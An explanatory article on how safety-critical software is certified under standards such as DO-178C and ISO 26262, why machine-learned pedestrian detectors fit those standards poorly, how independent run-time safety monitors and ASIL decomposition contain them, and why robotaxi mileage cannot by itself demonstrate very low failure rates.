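# Software-safety standards, machine-learned autonomy and independent run-time safety monitors

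## Background: how safety-critical software is normally trusted, and what a safety monitor is

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people, such as the programs that control an airliner's flight surfaces or a car's brakes. Engineers build confidence in it mainly by following a software-safety standard, which prescribes how they must specify, design, test and document the code. Machine learning fits this practice poorly because the program learns its behaviour from examples, so nobody has written down in detail what it should do, and engineers cannot read the result as they would ordinary code. One response is to leave the learned program unchanged and add a safety monitor, a small separate component that checks a few simple rules while the machine runs and slows or stops the machine if it breaks one.

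### Failure rates too low to test for

For systems that carry people, engineers commonly aim for no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation (10⁻⁹ per hour). Koopman and Wagner, in *Transportation CPS Safety Challenges*, convert this to one failure in 114,077 years of continuous operation. For less serious mishaps, such as a fatal crash of a single car, they put the tolerable rate closer to one per ten million hours.

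The billion-hour figure has a fairly rough origin. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, it dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that system faults caused roughly a tenth of them, so they set a limit of one accident per ten million hours for all system faults together. Checking every hazard against a shared limit was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and allotted each a hundredth of the total, or one failure per billion hours. The figure therefore applies to one kind of failure, not to a whole aircraft. The FAA treats it as an aid to judgement, and whatever the calculated probability, the design must not let a single fault cause a catastrophe.

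Testing cannot show that software meets such a figure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. With one copy on test, the first failure would take about 1.14 million years to appear on average. With 10,000 copies it would still take 114 years, and a single failure is weak statistical evidence. Fixing bugs during testing and extrapolating from the improvement does not help enough either. In one experiment that they reanalysed, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

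Standards therefore rely on process as well as tests. For a simple system, the FAA still accepts exhaustive testing and direct inspection. For a complex one, where nobody can list all the states the system might enter, it accepts a disciplined development process, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm. According to Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit*, complying with one such process standard, DO-178B, was the primary way to get software approved for commercial aircraft for about two decades. Its successor, DO-178C, appeared in December 2011.

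Following a process does not measure how often software fails, so the case for it rests largely on the historical record. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), at the airline fatality risk of 2022, a person would have to fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Pilots, maintenance crews and duplicate hardware also contributed to that safety record.

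### The V model

Engineers usually draw the process as a letter V, with increasingly detailed design down the left arm and testing up the right. For a driverless cart that carries parts through a factory where people also walk, they first study the hazards and write a requirement, such as that the cart must never exceed 2 metres per second. They then choose an architecture of sensor, computer, motor and brake, design the software modules, and write the code at the point of the V. Each kind of test on the right arm matches the level of design opposite it. Module tests check the code against the module design, integration tests check the assembled parts against the architecture, and a trial of the whole cart checks it against the original requirement. Records tie every requirement to the code that implements it and the test that covers it, so an auditor can trace the links in either direction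 and find what is missing.

The specification, at the top of the left arm, matters most because errors there are common and become expensive if they are found late. Checking code against the specification cannot catch them. IEC (2022), the international body behind the general functional-safety standard IEC 61508, cites a small British study of 34 incidents with control systems in chemical plants and machinery. A faulty specification was the primary cause in 44% of them, and more than 60% of the failures were already in the system before it entered service.

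This is why engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification means checking whether the cart matches its specification, for example whether it stays below 2 metres per second. Validation means checking whether the cart is safe enough for its real use, including whether 2 metres per second is slow enough around people who step out from behind shelves. A cart can pass verification and still be dangerous. In the conventional process the two support each other, because someone has reviewed the written requirements and judged them complete, and the tests then show that the product meets them.

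### Integrity levels

Applying the full process to every function would be wasteful, so standards give each function an integrity level based on how much rigour its risk demands. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. According to the IEC, a SIL 1 function reduces a risk by a factor of 10 to 100 and a SIL 4 function by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. If a hazard would kill one person every ten years without protection, a safety function with a reduction factor of 80 would reduce that to one death about every 800 years. For functions that run continuously, Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* puts SIL 4 at between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. Cars have their own scale, which runs from QM (ordinary quality management) through ASIL A to ASIL D.

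For software these numbers need some care. They apply to random hardware failures, such as a worn-out part, and the software company itemis points out that faults in a specification or a program have no meaningful probability of this kind. What the level changes for software is the strictness of the work. Aviation shows this most plainly, because DO-178C attaches a list of objectives to each level, which Rapita Systems, a supplier of verification tools, has counted. Set beside the FAA's allowable probabilities, the counts look like this:

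| Worst effect of a failure | Allowable probability per flight hour | DO-178C level | Objectives | Of which need independent checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 | 33 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 | 21 |
| Major: distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 | 8 |
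| Minor: discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ | D | 26 | 5 |
| None | no requirement | E | 0 | 0 |

The number of objectives more than doubles from level D to level C. It hardly grows from B to A, but people other than the developers must check twelve more of the objectives. According to the National Academies, higher levels also tend to bring redundant hardware and tighter limits on design and operation. A manufacturer who can justify a low level for a complicated function therefore saves a great deal of work, which is much of the appeal of safety monitors.

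### What changes with a learned component

A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. A pedestrian detector in a car is the standard example. Its developers collect many camera images and label the people in them. The detector is a neural network, which consists of millions of numerical parameters. A training algorithm adjusts these parameters step by step to reduce a score that counts the people the network missed in those images, the objects it mistook for people and the positions it got wrong.

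"Detect pedestrians" can stand at the top of the V's left arm, but below it there is no detailed definition of a pedestrian, only the one implicit in the images, and no design that an engineer could compare with a definition. The National Academies add that developers cannot trust a model on inputs outside the coverage of its training data, that coverage is hard to define for something as varied as camera images, and that inspecting the network's internals does not reveal the gaps. In 2025, they reported that many current standards for safety-related systems did not directly address machine learning, and that some ruled out certain uses of it.

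Developers can make the detector more sensitive so that it misses fewer people, but it will then report people who are not there. Koopman and Wagner thought it would be extremely difficult to reduce serious misses, such as failing to detect a child in a crosswalk, to one per ten million hours without an unacceptable number of stops at empty crosswalks.

### The safety monitor

Suppose a learned program now drives the factory cart. It chooses speed and direction from camera images, and nobody can show that it will always stay within the speed limit. The engineers add a second, much simpler computer. This computer reads its own wheel-speed sensor many times a second and compares each reading with the limit. If the speed is too high, the computer cuts power to the motor and applies the brake, whatever the learned program has commanded. The learned program is the monitored function, and the second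 computer is the safety monitor.

The idea of a safety monitor is older than machine learning. The IEC's examples of ordinary safety systems include a valve that brings equipment carrying a patient to a safe stop if it exceeds a set speed. Using a monitor to contain a program that no one can fully check is newer. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Safety for UGVs* (unmanned ground vehicles) describes such a monitor, which is completely independent of the vehicle's other systems and has rules that can vary with the mission and with how close people are. Engineers can take such a monitor through the whole V-model because it has a written requirement, a short program and a manageable set of tests.

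A safety monitor needs four things to work. The first is a rule, or safety invariant, which is a condition that must always hold for the system to count as safe and that a computer can check while the system runs. For example, "speed below 2 metres per second" can serve as a safety invariant, but "do not endanger anyone" must first be translated into quantities that a sensor can measure.

A monitor also needs a trustworthy way to sense whether the rule holds. A wheel sensor is usually enough for checking speed, although it reads zero if the wheel locks while the cart is sliding. A rule about keeping clear of pedestrians is much harder to check because the monitor must detect the pedestrians. If it uses a learned detector, the original problem of trusting learned software now applies to the monitor.

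The next requirement is a trustworthy safe response, which for the cart is a stop. A fail-silent system shuts down when it detects a fault, and Koopman and Wagner observe that this works well for lifts and trains. An aircraft cannot shut down in the air, so it has to be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working long enough to reach safety, in this case at a diversion airport. Cars fall in between, because cutting the engine is safe much of the time, but not while the car is accelerating onto a highway with no shoulder.

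Finally, the monitor must be independent of what it monitors, so that one fault cannot disable both. The FAA gives a calculation for pairs of failures, one of which can stay hidden. If the hidden failure is present no more than a thousandth of the time, the other may occur about once per million flight hours, and the two will still coincide only about once per billion. If the hidden failure is a failed monitor, the function it guards may therefore fail a thousand times more often than would be allowed without the monitor. But multiplying the two figures is valid only if the failures are independent, and the FAA warns that they may not be in practice. A shared power supply or a mistake in a shared specification can cause both to fail. Butler and Finelli found the same weakness in schemes that run several separately written versions of a program side by side, because nobody could justify the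 assumption that the versions fail independently. A monitor is less exposed to this problem because it does a different and simpler job, but its designers may still share a wrong belief about the world with the designers of the function it guards.

Even with all this in place, a monitor can make two kinds of error. It may miss a dangerous situation or react too late. Its coverage is the share of dangerous situations that it catches and resolves in time. It may also intervene when the monitored function was behaving safely, which is a false alarm. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. If the cart can gain 1 metre per second every second, and the monitor and brake together need 0.2 seconds to act, the monitor has to trip at 1.8 metres per second to keep the cart under 2. It will then also stop a cart that is cruising safely at a steady 1.9.

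Conventional standards may not validate learned autonomy, because a developer could carry out every prescribed step that still makes sense for a learned component and still lack good evidence that the vehicle is safe. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) saw significant challenges in certifying such algorithms directly, and thought it more feasible to arrange the system so that existing software-safety methods could still apply. *Building Safer UGVs with Run-time Safety Invariants* (Wagner, Koopman and colleagues, 2009) proposed such an arrangement for military vehicles that have to work alongside soldiers without physical barriers. Safety criticality would be confined to a monitor, so that only a small amount of simple code would have to be trusted at the highest integrity level. This works only to the extent that a few checkable rules cover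 the ways the vehicle can hurt someone.

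## ISO 26262 applied to a learned pedestrian detector

ISO 26262 is the car industry's adaptation of the general standard IEC 61508. Its Part 6 covers software and follows the V model. The first edition (2011) was based on the assumption that programmers would write the code or generate it from models they had drawn. The second edition (2018) extended the standard to trucks, buses and motorcycles but added no process for training a neural network.

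In their 2016 paper, Koopman and Wagner named five areas in which autonomous vehicles are hard to test under the V model: the absence of a driver, complex requirements, non-deterministic algorithms, learning from examples, and the need to keep operating after a failure. Several of these apply to a pedestrian detector, and the absence of a driver matters before software design begins.

### The integrity level without a driver

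A function's ASIL depends on how badly a failure could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter, and how easily the driver or other people could avoid the harm. In a car with automatic emergency braking and a human driver, the driver may still see a pedestrian the detector misses and brake, so engineers can rate the failure as controllable. For the most severe and most frequent hazards, the rating "simply controllable" leads to ASIL B. In a driverless car nobody can step in, so the same failure leads to ASIL D.

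Even a driver still in the seat may be a poor fallback. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) points out that drivers who overestimate an assistance system stop monitoring it and lose the skill they need to take over. ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a source of harm from a malfunction, but in this case every component may be working as designed, so the paper recommends a broader definition.

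### Training images in place of requirements

A software requirement for a hand-written braking function might be "apply full braking within 0.1 seconds of a stop command". Engineers can refine this requirement in later documents, and a reviewer can check each document against it. When the requirement is "detect pedestrians", training images replace those documents. This breaks ISO 26262's assumption that engineers have fully specified a component before they build it.

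A specification defines the correct output for every input of a given kind, including inputs nobody has seen, whereas a set of 100,000 labelled images defines it only for those images. Agreement with those images is also weak evidence that the network will work on new ones, because the training algorithm adjusted the network until it agreed with them. Dangerous cases also tend to be rare, so a set that accurately represents ordinary traffic may contain very few of them.

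Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, looked at how much of the missing specification people could still write down. One of their rules is that an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up, is a pedestrian. This is almost always right about the objects it covers, but it leaves out a person in a wheelchair, a person with one arm and a person whose head is hidden behind something. Another rule, that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall, excludes lamp posts but not dogs or litter bins. Many objects satisfy the second rule but not the first, and only examples can sort them.

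The wheelchair example also shows why images are harder to review than text. The word "standing" in a requirement may help a reviewer notice that it excludes wheelchair users, but a reviewer looking through photographs that include none has to think of them unprompted.

Partial rules are still useful because they apply to an unlimited number of images. Salay and Czarnecki write each one as a precondition and a postcondition. For every image *I* that meets the precondition, *I* and the detector's answer *F(I)* must together meet the postcondition. A complete specification allows exactly one answer for each valid image, while a partial one may allow several. The two also add invariances, which require the answer to stay the same after a change *g* to the image: *F(g(I)) = F(I)*. If *g* adds snow to a street scene, developers can check, without labelling the new image, that the detector still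 finds the same people. But a program that checked the rule about arms and legs might itself need a learned leg detector, because "leg" and "torso" have no complete definition in terms of pixels either.

Salay and Czarnecki therefore proposed that developers write the strongest partial specification they can, along with a specification of the data. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which adopts the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 unchanged, gives four criteria for such data. If the hazard is hitting someone on a crosswalk at night, the developers check that the data include night-time crosswalks, that they cover the reasonable variations (rain, dark clothing, a wheelchair), that each variation has enough diverse examples, and that the detector's answers stay stable across images that a person would group together.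 An auditor could examine all of this, but people still write the list of variations, and any variation they didn't think of will be missing from both the training data and the test data.

### Readable design and code review

ISO 26262 lists ten design principles for software units, including a single entry and exit point for each function, limited use of pointers and no recursion. The program that runs a neural network could probably follow them all, because it consists mostly of loops that multiply and add numbers. But what the detector treats as a pedestrian depends on millions of parameters that the program reads from a file, and the principles do not cover parameters. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, engineers can review the ordinary C++ libraries underneath a network under existing safety standards, but the trained model is likely to need other methods, or to have no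 adequate ones.

The standard's review methods include walk-throughs and inspections, in which people read the design and look for mistakes. According to Salay and Czarnecki, these would be useful even without a specification, because everyone is an expert on what a pedestrian looks like and could recognise bad logic. Their example is a detector that relies on an image's average brightness, which might correlate with the presence of pedestrians in the training data but does not make anything a pedestrian. A reviewer would reject this rule at once in readable code but cannot see it in a table of weights.

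Explanation tools recover some of this. A heat map marks the parts of an image that contributed most to an answer, and may show that the detector was responding to the crosswalk rather than the person on it. Salay and Czarnecki warn against tools that learn to produce plausible justifications, since the justifications may not reflect how the network reached its answer. Even a correct account of the network's middle layers does not by itself justify a safety claim, because processing in the other layers may invalidate it.

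The difficulty grows as more of the car's software is learned. ISO 26262 relies on a stable division of software into small parts that people can understand and test separately. An end-to-end network, which turns camera images directly into steering commands, has no such parts. Analysts may find something like a lane detector inside it, but that structure emerged in training and can change arbitrarily when developers retrain the network on slightly different data. Salay and colleagues therefore advised that ISO 26262 should not encourage end-to-end learning, and that developers should use learned components only inside a human-designed architecture.

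### Tests and structural coverage

A tester can run a detector on images without understanding it, so testing looks easier, but the first obstacle is defining a pass. Salay and Czarnecki read ISO 26262 as requiring developers to treat every failed software test as serious, at every ASIL. This is reasonable for ordinary code, because a programmer can remove any error that a known input reveals. But a learned detector nearly always makes some errors on its test set. If it finds the pedestrian in 99.9% of 100,000 test cases, it misses 100, and its developers can't fix each miss by correcting a line of code.

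The standard also requires a measure of how thoroughly the tests exercise the program. The simplest is statement coverage, the share of the program's statements that ran at least once during testing. This is a useful check for hand-written software. If a programmer had written a special rule for wheelchair users, the rule would have its own lines of code, and those lines would show up as unexecuted if the tests included no wheelchair users.

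In a simplified neural detector, each neuron in each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by stored weights, adds them up and replaces a negative total with zero. The detector then reports a pedestrian if the final score is above a threshold. Its loops run through every layer whatever the picture shows, so one photograph of a person it recognises executes every statement. A photograph of an empty road exercises the other outcome of the final comparison. These two tests achieve full statement coverage and full branch coverage (the share of decisions that have gone each way), although neither included a child, a wheelchair or a night scene. The same statements would run if a developer loaded weights that recognise traffic cones instead.

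Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that, for most of the networks they tested, a single randomly chosen input executed 100% of the code while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons.

ISO 26262's most demanding measure of test coverage is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. If a program brakes when an obstacle is close and the car is moving, the tests must show that each condition can change the decision by itself. Three tests are enough: both conditions true, only the first true, and only the second true. According to *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018), full MC/DC for neural networks is either trivial or intractable, depending on the function that each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. The smooth function tanh contains no decision, so there is nothing to cover. The common function ReLU, which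 replaces negative sums with zero, puts a decision into every neuron, and a large network has far too many of these to cover.

Researchers have proposed substitutes that measure activity inside the network. Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes others, including one based on whether each neuron has ever been among the most active in its layer, and four MC/DC variants based on whether neurons in one layer can independently affect those in the next.

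Measures such as neuron coverage can help to find errors. Pei and colleagues searched for inputs that both activated unused neurons and made several networks trained for the same task disagree. When the networks disagree, at least one must be wrong. The search took about a second on a laptop to find each error, across 15 networks with 132,057 neurons in total. One driving network correctly steered left in one image but steered right, into a guardrail, in a slightly darker copy. But much of the search's success came from looking for disagreement between networks, and Pei and colleagues thought that high neuron coverage alone might not expose many errors.

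The substitutes are weaker evidence that testing is complete. A condition such as "the car is moving" describes a situation on the road, but a neuron usually does not. A developer who has reached 95% neuron coverage therefore cannot tell which pedestrians the remaining 5% concern. The underlying reason, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, is that the structure of most learned software does not correspond to the structure of the problem. In ordinary software the two correspond roughly, so tests of one are informative about the other.

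### Traceability and re-validation after a change

Suppose the developers discover that their detector misses wheelchair users. In a hand-written program, they would add a requirement and some code, link both to new tests, and focus re-testing on the parts the change could affect. This works because engineers normally design safety measures not to interfere with one another.

To make a learned detector recognise wheelchair users, developers add several thousand photographs of them and train it again. They can trace the hazard to a requirement and the requirement to those photographs, but they cannot trace it further because no identifiable group of parameters implements it. Training may also change every parameter, so data added to reduce one risk can weaken the protection against another. The new detector may find wheelchair users but miss some children that the old one found, and developers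 cannot test the two effects separately.

Salay and colleagues add that even retraining on the same images can produce a different network, because the algorithm may reach a different one of many possible solutions. The two networks may behave alike on average and still differ greatly internally, which makes it hard to reuse any part of an earlier safety assessment. Each repair therefore requires validating the whole detector again. The National Academies, however, describe a commercial move from the V model towards DevOps, in which companies improve and release software continuously.

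Even an unchanged detector may need new validation, for example if the streets come to look different from the training images or the company mounts the camera at another angle on next year's car.

### How much of Part 6 still applies

Salay and his co-authors twice reviewed the software part of ISO 26262 method by method, using the 2011 edition. In 2017 they counted 75 techniques, 34 of them for individual software units, the level at which they assumed companies would use machine learning. About 40% of the unit-level techniques, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes, did not apply to a learned component. Others applied directly, mostly because they treat the software as a black box, or could apply after some adaptation. Much of the standard therefore remained usable, but the highly recommended techniques that applied directly were mostly for the lower ASILs.

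The 2018 assessment lists 83 methods, eight more than the earlier count, which seems to have left out the eight coding guidelines. In the 2018 assessment, Salay and Czarnecki asked what a developer loses without a specification, and what a developer loses without a readable implementation. They gave each highly recommended method a weight of 2 and each recommended one a weight of 1, then calculated the share of the total weight that remained usable, averaged over the four ASILs. If a category had one highly recommended method and two recommended ones, and only the highly recommended one were usable, it would score 2 out of 4, or 0.50.

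| Condition | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but a readable implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but no readable implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

A neural pedestrian detector has neither a complete specification nor a readable implementation, and the assessment did not score this combination. If a usable method must work under both conditions, at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain. These fractions count methods and do not measure safety, and some of the lost methods, such as naming rules, would not have made the detector safer anyway. The loss of inspections and of tests based on complete requirements is more serious because the V model depends on them.

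Salay and Czarnecki thought that learning might be the only practical way to build a pedestrian detector, since people recognise pedestrians partly by example. They proposed new requirements for data, training and the choice of model. When these cannot provide enough rigour, or would cost too much, they recommended wrapping the learned component in an architecture that tolerates its errors.

### ASIL decomposition

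Part 9 of ISO 26262 already allows engineers to split a safety requirement between two redundant parts and develop one or both to a lower level than the original. The permitted splits are as follows.

| Original level | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | D + QM, C + A, or B + B |
| ASIL C | C + QM, or B + A |
| ASIL B | B + QM, or A + A |
| ASIL A | A + QM |

For learned software, D + QM is the most useful pair, because the learned software can stay as it is, at QM, while the monitor meets ASIL D. Koopman and Wagner recommended this kind of architecture in 2016 under the name monitor/actuator pair. The actuator contains the complex autonomy, and the monitor contains the simpler safety functions. They combined the architecture with a phased introduction, in which the company gradually relaxes restrictions on where and when the vehicle drives, and with fault injection, which means deliberately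 inserting errors to see how the system responds. Aviation has its own standard for monitor/actuator pairs, ASTM F3269.

One of the two conditions on the split is that each part must be able to meet the original safety requirement by itself. In a D + QM pair, the monitor has to prevent the collision even if the learned software produces nonsense. Many checks that are easy to write don't meet this condition. For example, a monitor that rejects any detected pedestrian taller than 8 feet may catch some false detections, but it can't prevent a collision with a person the detector has missed.

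The parts must also be independent, meaning that a fault in one must not spread to the other and no single cause may disable both. A programming error in the learned software could overwrite the monitor's memory if the two share a computer, and low sun could blind a camera that serves both. Engineers may develop one part to a lower level only because the other backs it up. If glare disables the detector and the monitor together, the car is relying on QM software for an ASIL D hazard. If the analysis cannot show independence, both parts keep the original level, and the developers again face the problem of developing a neural network to ASIL D.

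Using two learned detectors is harder than the B + B row suggests. Networks trained on the same photographs share the same gaps, so if the photographs include no wheelchairs, neither network has been trained to detect one. The Bureau of Indian Standards text suggests using different teams, labelling rules, training data and sensors to make the two networks less likely to fail together. Each network still has to reach ASIL B, and the same methods are missing.

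The monitor therefore needs a requirement that a programmer can implement without machine learning. Salay and Czarnecki suggest making the original requirement stricter. Nobody can fully specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", but lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), radar and conventional signal processing can meet the requirement "detect obstacles within 10 metres". Since every pedestrian is an obstacle, a car that avoids all obstacles avoids all pedestrians.

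The stated aim of this arrangement is a zero error rate, which overstates what it can achieve, because a sensor can still miss an object. It also causes false alarms, since the car will brake for a cardboard box. The stricter rule doesn't help when the car can't avoid hitting one of two obstacles and must distinguish which of them is a person. Limits on a learned component can also be so tight that they alone determine the system's behavior, and the learned component adds nothing.

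Another of their designs applies the simple rule, which treats any object under 8 feet as a pedestrian, only when the learned detector reports low confidence. This causes fewer unnecessary stops but gives up much of the protection, because neural networks often make mistakes with high confidence. If the detector classifies a wheelchair user as a parked bicycle with high confidence, the rule is not applied.

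### What later standards add

ISO 21448, published as a full standard in 2022, deals with the safety of the intended functionality. It covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, which ISO 26262's definition of a hazard excludes. For example, a detector may run exactly as designed and still fail to recognise a person in a wheelchair. The draft that Salay and Czarnecki examined in 2018 handled such limitations through hazard analysis and vehicle-level tests, but had no counterpart to the software development requirements in Part 6 of ISO 26262.

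UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020 and in its third edition by 2023, relies less on prescribed steps than ISO 26262 does. It requires the developer to present an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its stated use, and lists topics the argument must address. A learned detector can be part of such a case, but the developer and an independent assessor still have to judge whether the evidence for it is good enough.

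ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, is the first of these documents devoted to AI in production cars. According to the safety company UL, experts from 17 countries developed it as an extension of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It sets out safety-related properties that developers can use to build an assurance claim. It focuses on machine learning but does not cover particular methods in detail, such as the deep neural networks that most pedestrian detectors use. It is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard, and ISO marked it for revision in February 2026.

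TR 5469 applies across industries and classifies each use of AI by usage level and technology class. The usage level describes how much the AI can influence safety. Level A1 is for AI that can make automated decisions within a safety-relevant system, and level D is for AI that engineers have separated so well that it cannot affect the safety function. The technology class describes how well engineers can assure the AI. Class I fits existing safety standards. Class II does not fully fit them, but additional methods can close the gap. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, no adequate set of methods was known for class III when the report appeared.

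A pedestrian detector that can trigger or withhold braking would be at level A1, and its network would probably fall into class II or III. The report allows a class II network if training ends before the system enters service and developers meet an "appropriate set of requirements", which they have to work out for each application. If the detector is moved to level D, existing safety concepts suffice whatever its class. This is close to the reasoning behind a D + QM split, and the report states a preference for a failure-tolerant architecture over improving the AI alone.

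Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440 (*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*), is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says the document is needed because existing general safety standards do not cover AI comprehensively, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. According to a notice from DIN, the German standards body, the first part covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that keep an AI system safe. The third part, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

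None of these documents bans a learned component from a highly critical role, but they also don't list steps that would qualify a neural pedestrian detector for ASIL D on its own. Where ISO 26262 had a gap, they mostly require the developer to supply a safety argument.

### Assuring the component or trusting it less

Engineers disagree about what that argument should rest on. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, revised 2025) distinguishes two approaches. In the trustworthiness perspective, developers try to justify confidence in the learned component itself through careful training, analysis, testing and built-in restrictions. In the dependability perspective, which Bloomfield and Rushby favour, designers trust the learned component as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that guard against its failures.

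In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) examined how to certify the learned component. The group included engineers from Airbus, Renault, Continental, Thales and the French railway company SNCF, and it considered systems of every criticality. To keep the problem manageable, they considered only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. They identified seven main challenges: probabilistic assessment, resilience, specifiability, data quality, explainability, robustness and verifiability. Several of these closely match the gaps in ISO 26262.

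Delseny and colleagues argue for persisting partly because engineers and regulators built up DO-178C and ISO 26262 gradually, from practice, and they think standards for machine learning should grow the same way. They also break down a model's errors by cause. The chosen type of model may be unable to represent the right answer, the training images may be too limited a sample, or the training algorithm may stop before it finds the best available parameters. A developer who knows which of these explains the missed wheelchair users has some idea whether to change the network, the data or the training, but is still far from showing that misses are rare enough for ASIL D.

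Bloomfield and Rushby object to this last step. They welcome work that makes learned components more reliable, but assurance in their sense requires a justified claim that failures will stay below some bound, such as one in a million demands. Butler and Finelli showed that testing alone cannot support the strictest bounds. For conventional software, engineers supplement testing with a nearly complete understanding of the design, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible at present for learned components. They also regard proposals for AI with guaranteed safety as speculative. Their alternative is to limit the damage a learned component can do without claiming to understand it, as engineers already do when they use commercial software of uncertain origin in critical systems.

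Perception is the main difficulty for the dependability approach, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that it is often hard to build a guard that locates pedestrians without machine learning. They therefore treat the two perspectives as ends of a spectrum, with designers taking more or less credit for the learned parts. A first guard might use learned perception and be backed by a simpler or different guard, and so on down to conventional software that engineers can fully assure. They also suggest narrowing the conditions in which each component has to work. Both approaches depend on such limits to some extent because, as the National Academies point out, a safety case holds only where the real operating environment resembles the one the designers considered.

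How much a safety case must rely on a pedestrian detector depends largely on the consequences of a false alarm. A delivery vehicle at walking pace can stop for every solid object in its path, so its run-time monitor hardly needs to recognise anything. On a motorway, hard braking for a plastic bag can cause a crash, so the monitor has to distinguish between objects. The more finely it must distinguish them, the more it needs the learned perception it is supposed to check.

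## Robotaxi mileage as a substitute for process

A company that cannot validate a machine-learned driver by following a standard could try to validate it with road mileage. If its cars drive far enough without killing anyone, nobody would need to understand the network's design. The distance required depends on the failure rate the company wants to demonstrate.

### Three billion hours without a failure

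If a million people each drive the same model of car for an hour a day, they accumulate a billion hours in 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years. A target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours therefore allows this fleet about one such failure in that time.

Showing that the cars meet the target takes about three times as long. If failures occur at random at an average rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence, the test must be long enough that a car no better than the target would have only a 5% chance of finishing it without a failure. This requires λT to be about 3, so T ≈ 3/λ, which statisticians call the rule of three. With λ at 10⁻⁹, T is about three billion hours. The million owners would need just over eight years, and they would be the test subjects throughout. A test fleet of 100 cars running day and night would need about 3,400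 years.

A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Even a car ten times safer than the target would have about a one in four chance of a failure within the three billion hours. Butler and Finelli described the same obstacle.

### The human fatality rate as a target

A regulator might ask only that robotaxis kill people no more often than human drivers do. *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, gives an early estimate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the first half of 2026, or one per 98 million miles. By the rule of three, a company would have to drive about 294 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars do better than this. At an average of 30 mph, the human rate is one death per 3.3 million hours, so demonstrating a rate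 of one failure per billion hours would take about 300 times as much driving.

The public may expect driverless cars to be safer than human drivers, not just as safe. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that even a tenth of Germany's roughly 3,200 annual road deaths would be a disaster if driverless cars caused them. They find it plausible that the cars should be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. For a factor of 100, the rule of three requires 29 billion miles without a death.

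The best-known version of this calculation is *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation. Using the fatality rate of the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles, they calculated that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving around the clock at 25 mph. Measuring the cars' actual fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. They concluded that companies could not prove the cars safe by test-driving them before putting them on sale.

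Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi business, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, nearly matching the smaller figure of 275 million. Its total was over 220 million three months earlier (Quartz, 2026), so at that pace it would have passed 275 million in July. But Waymo drove these miles while running a taxi service, after deciding on other grounds that the cars were ready. Kalra and Paddock's figure also assumed no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been involved in at least one fatal crash.

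### Injury crashes

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the five areas where it has driven most: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts every crash regardless of fault and includes injuries to people outside its car.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
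| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

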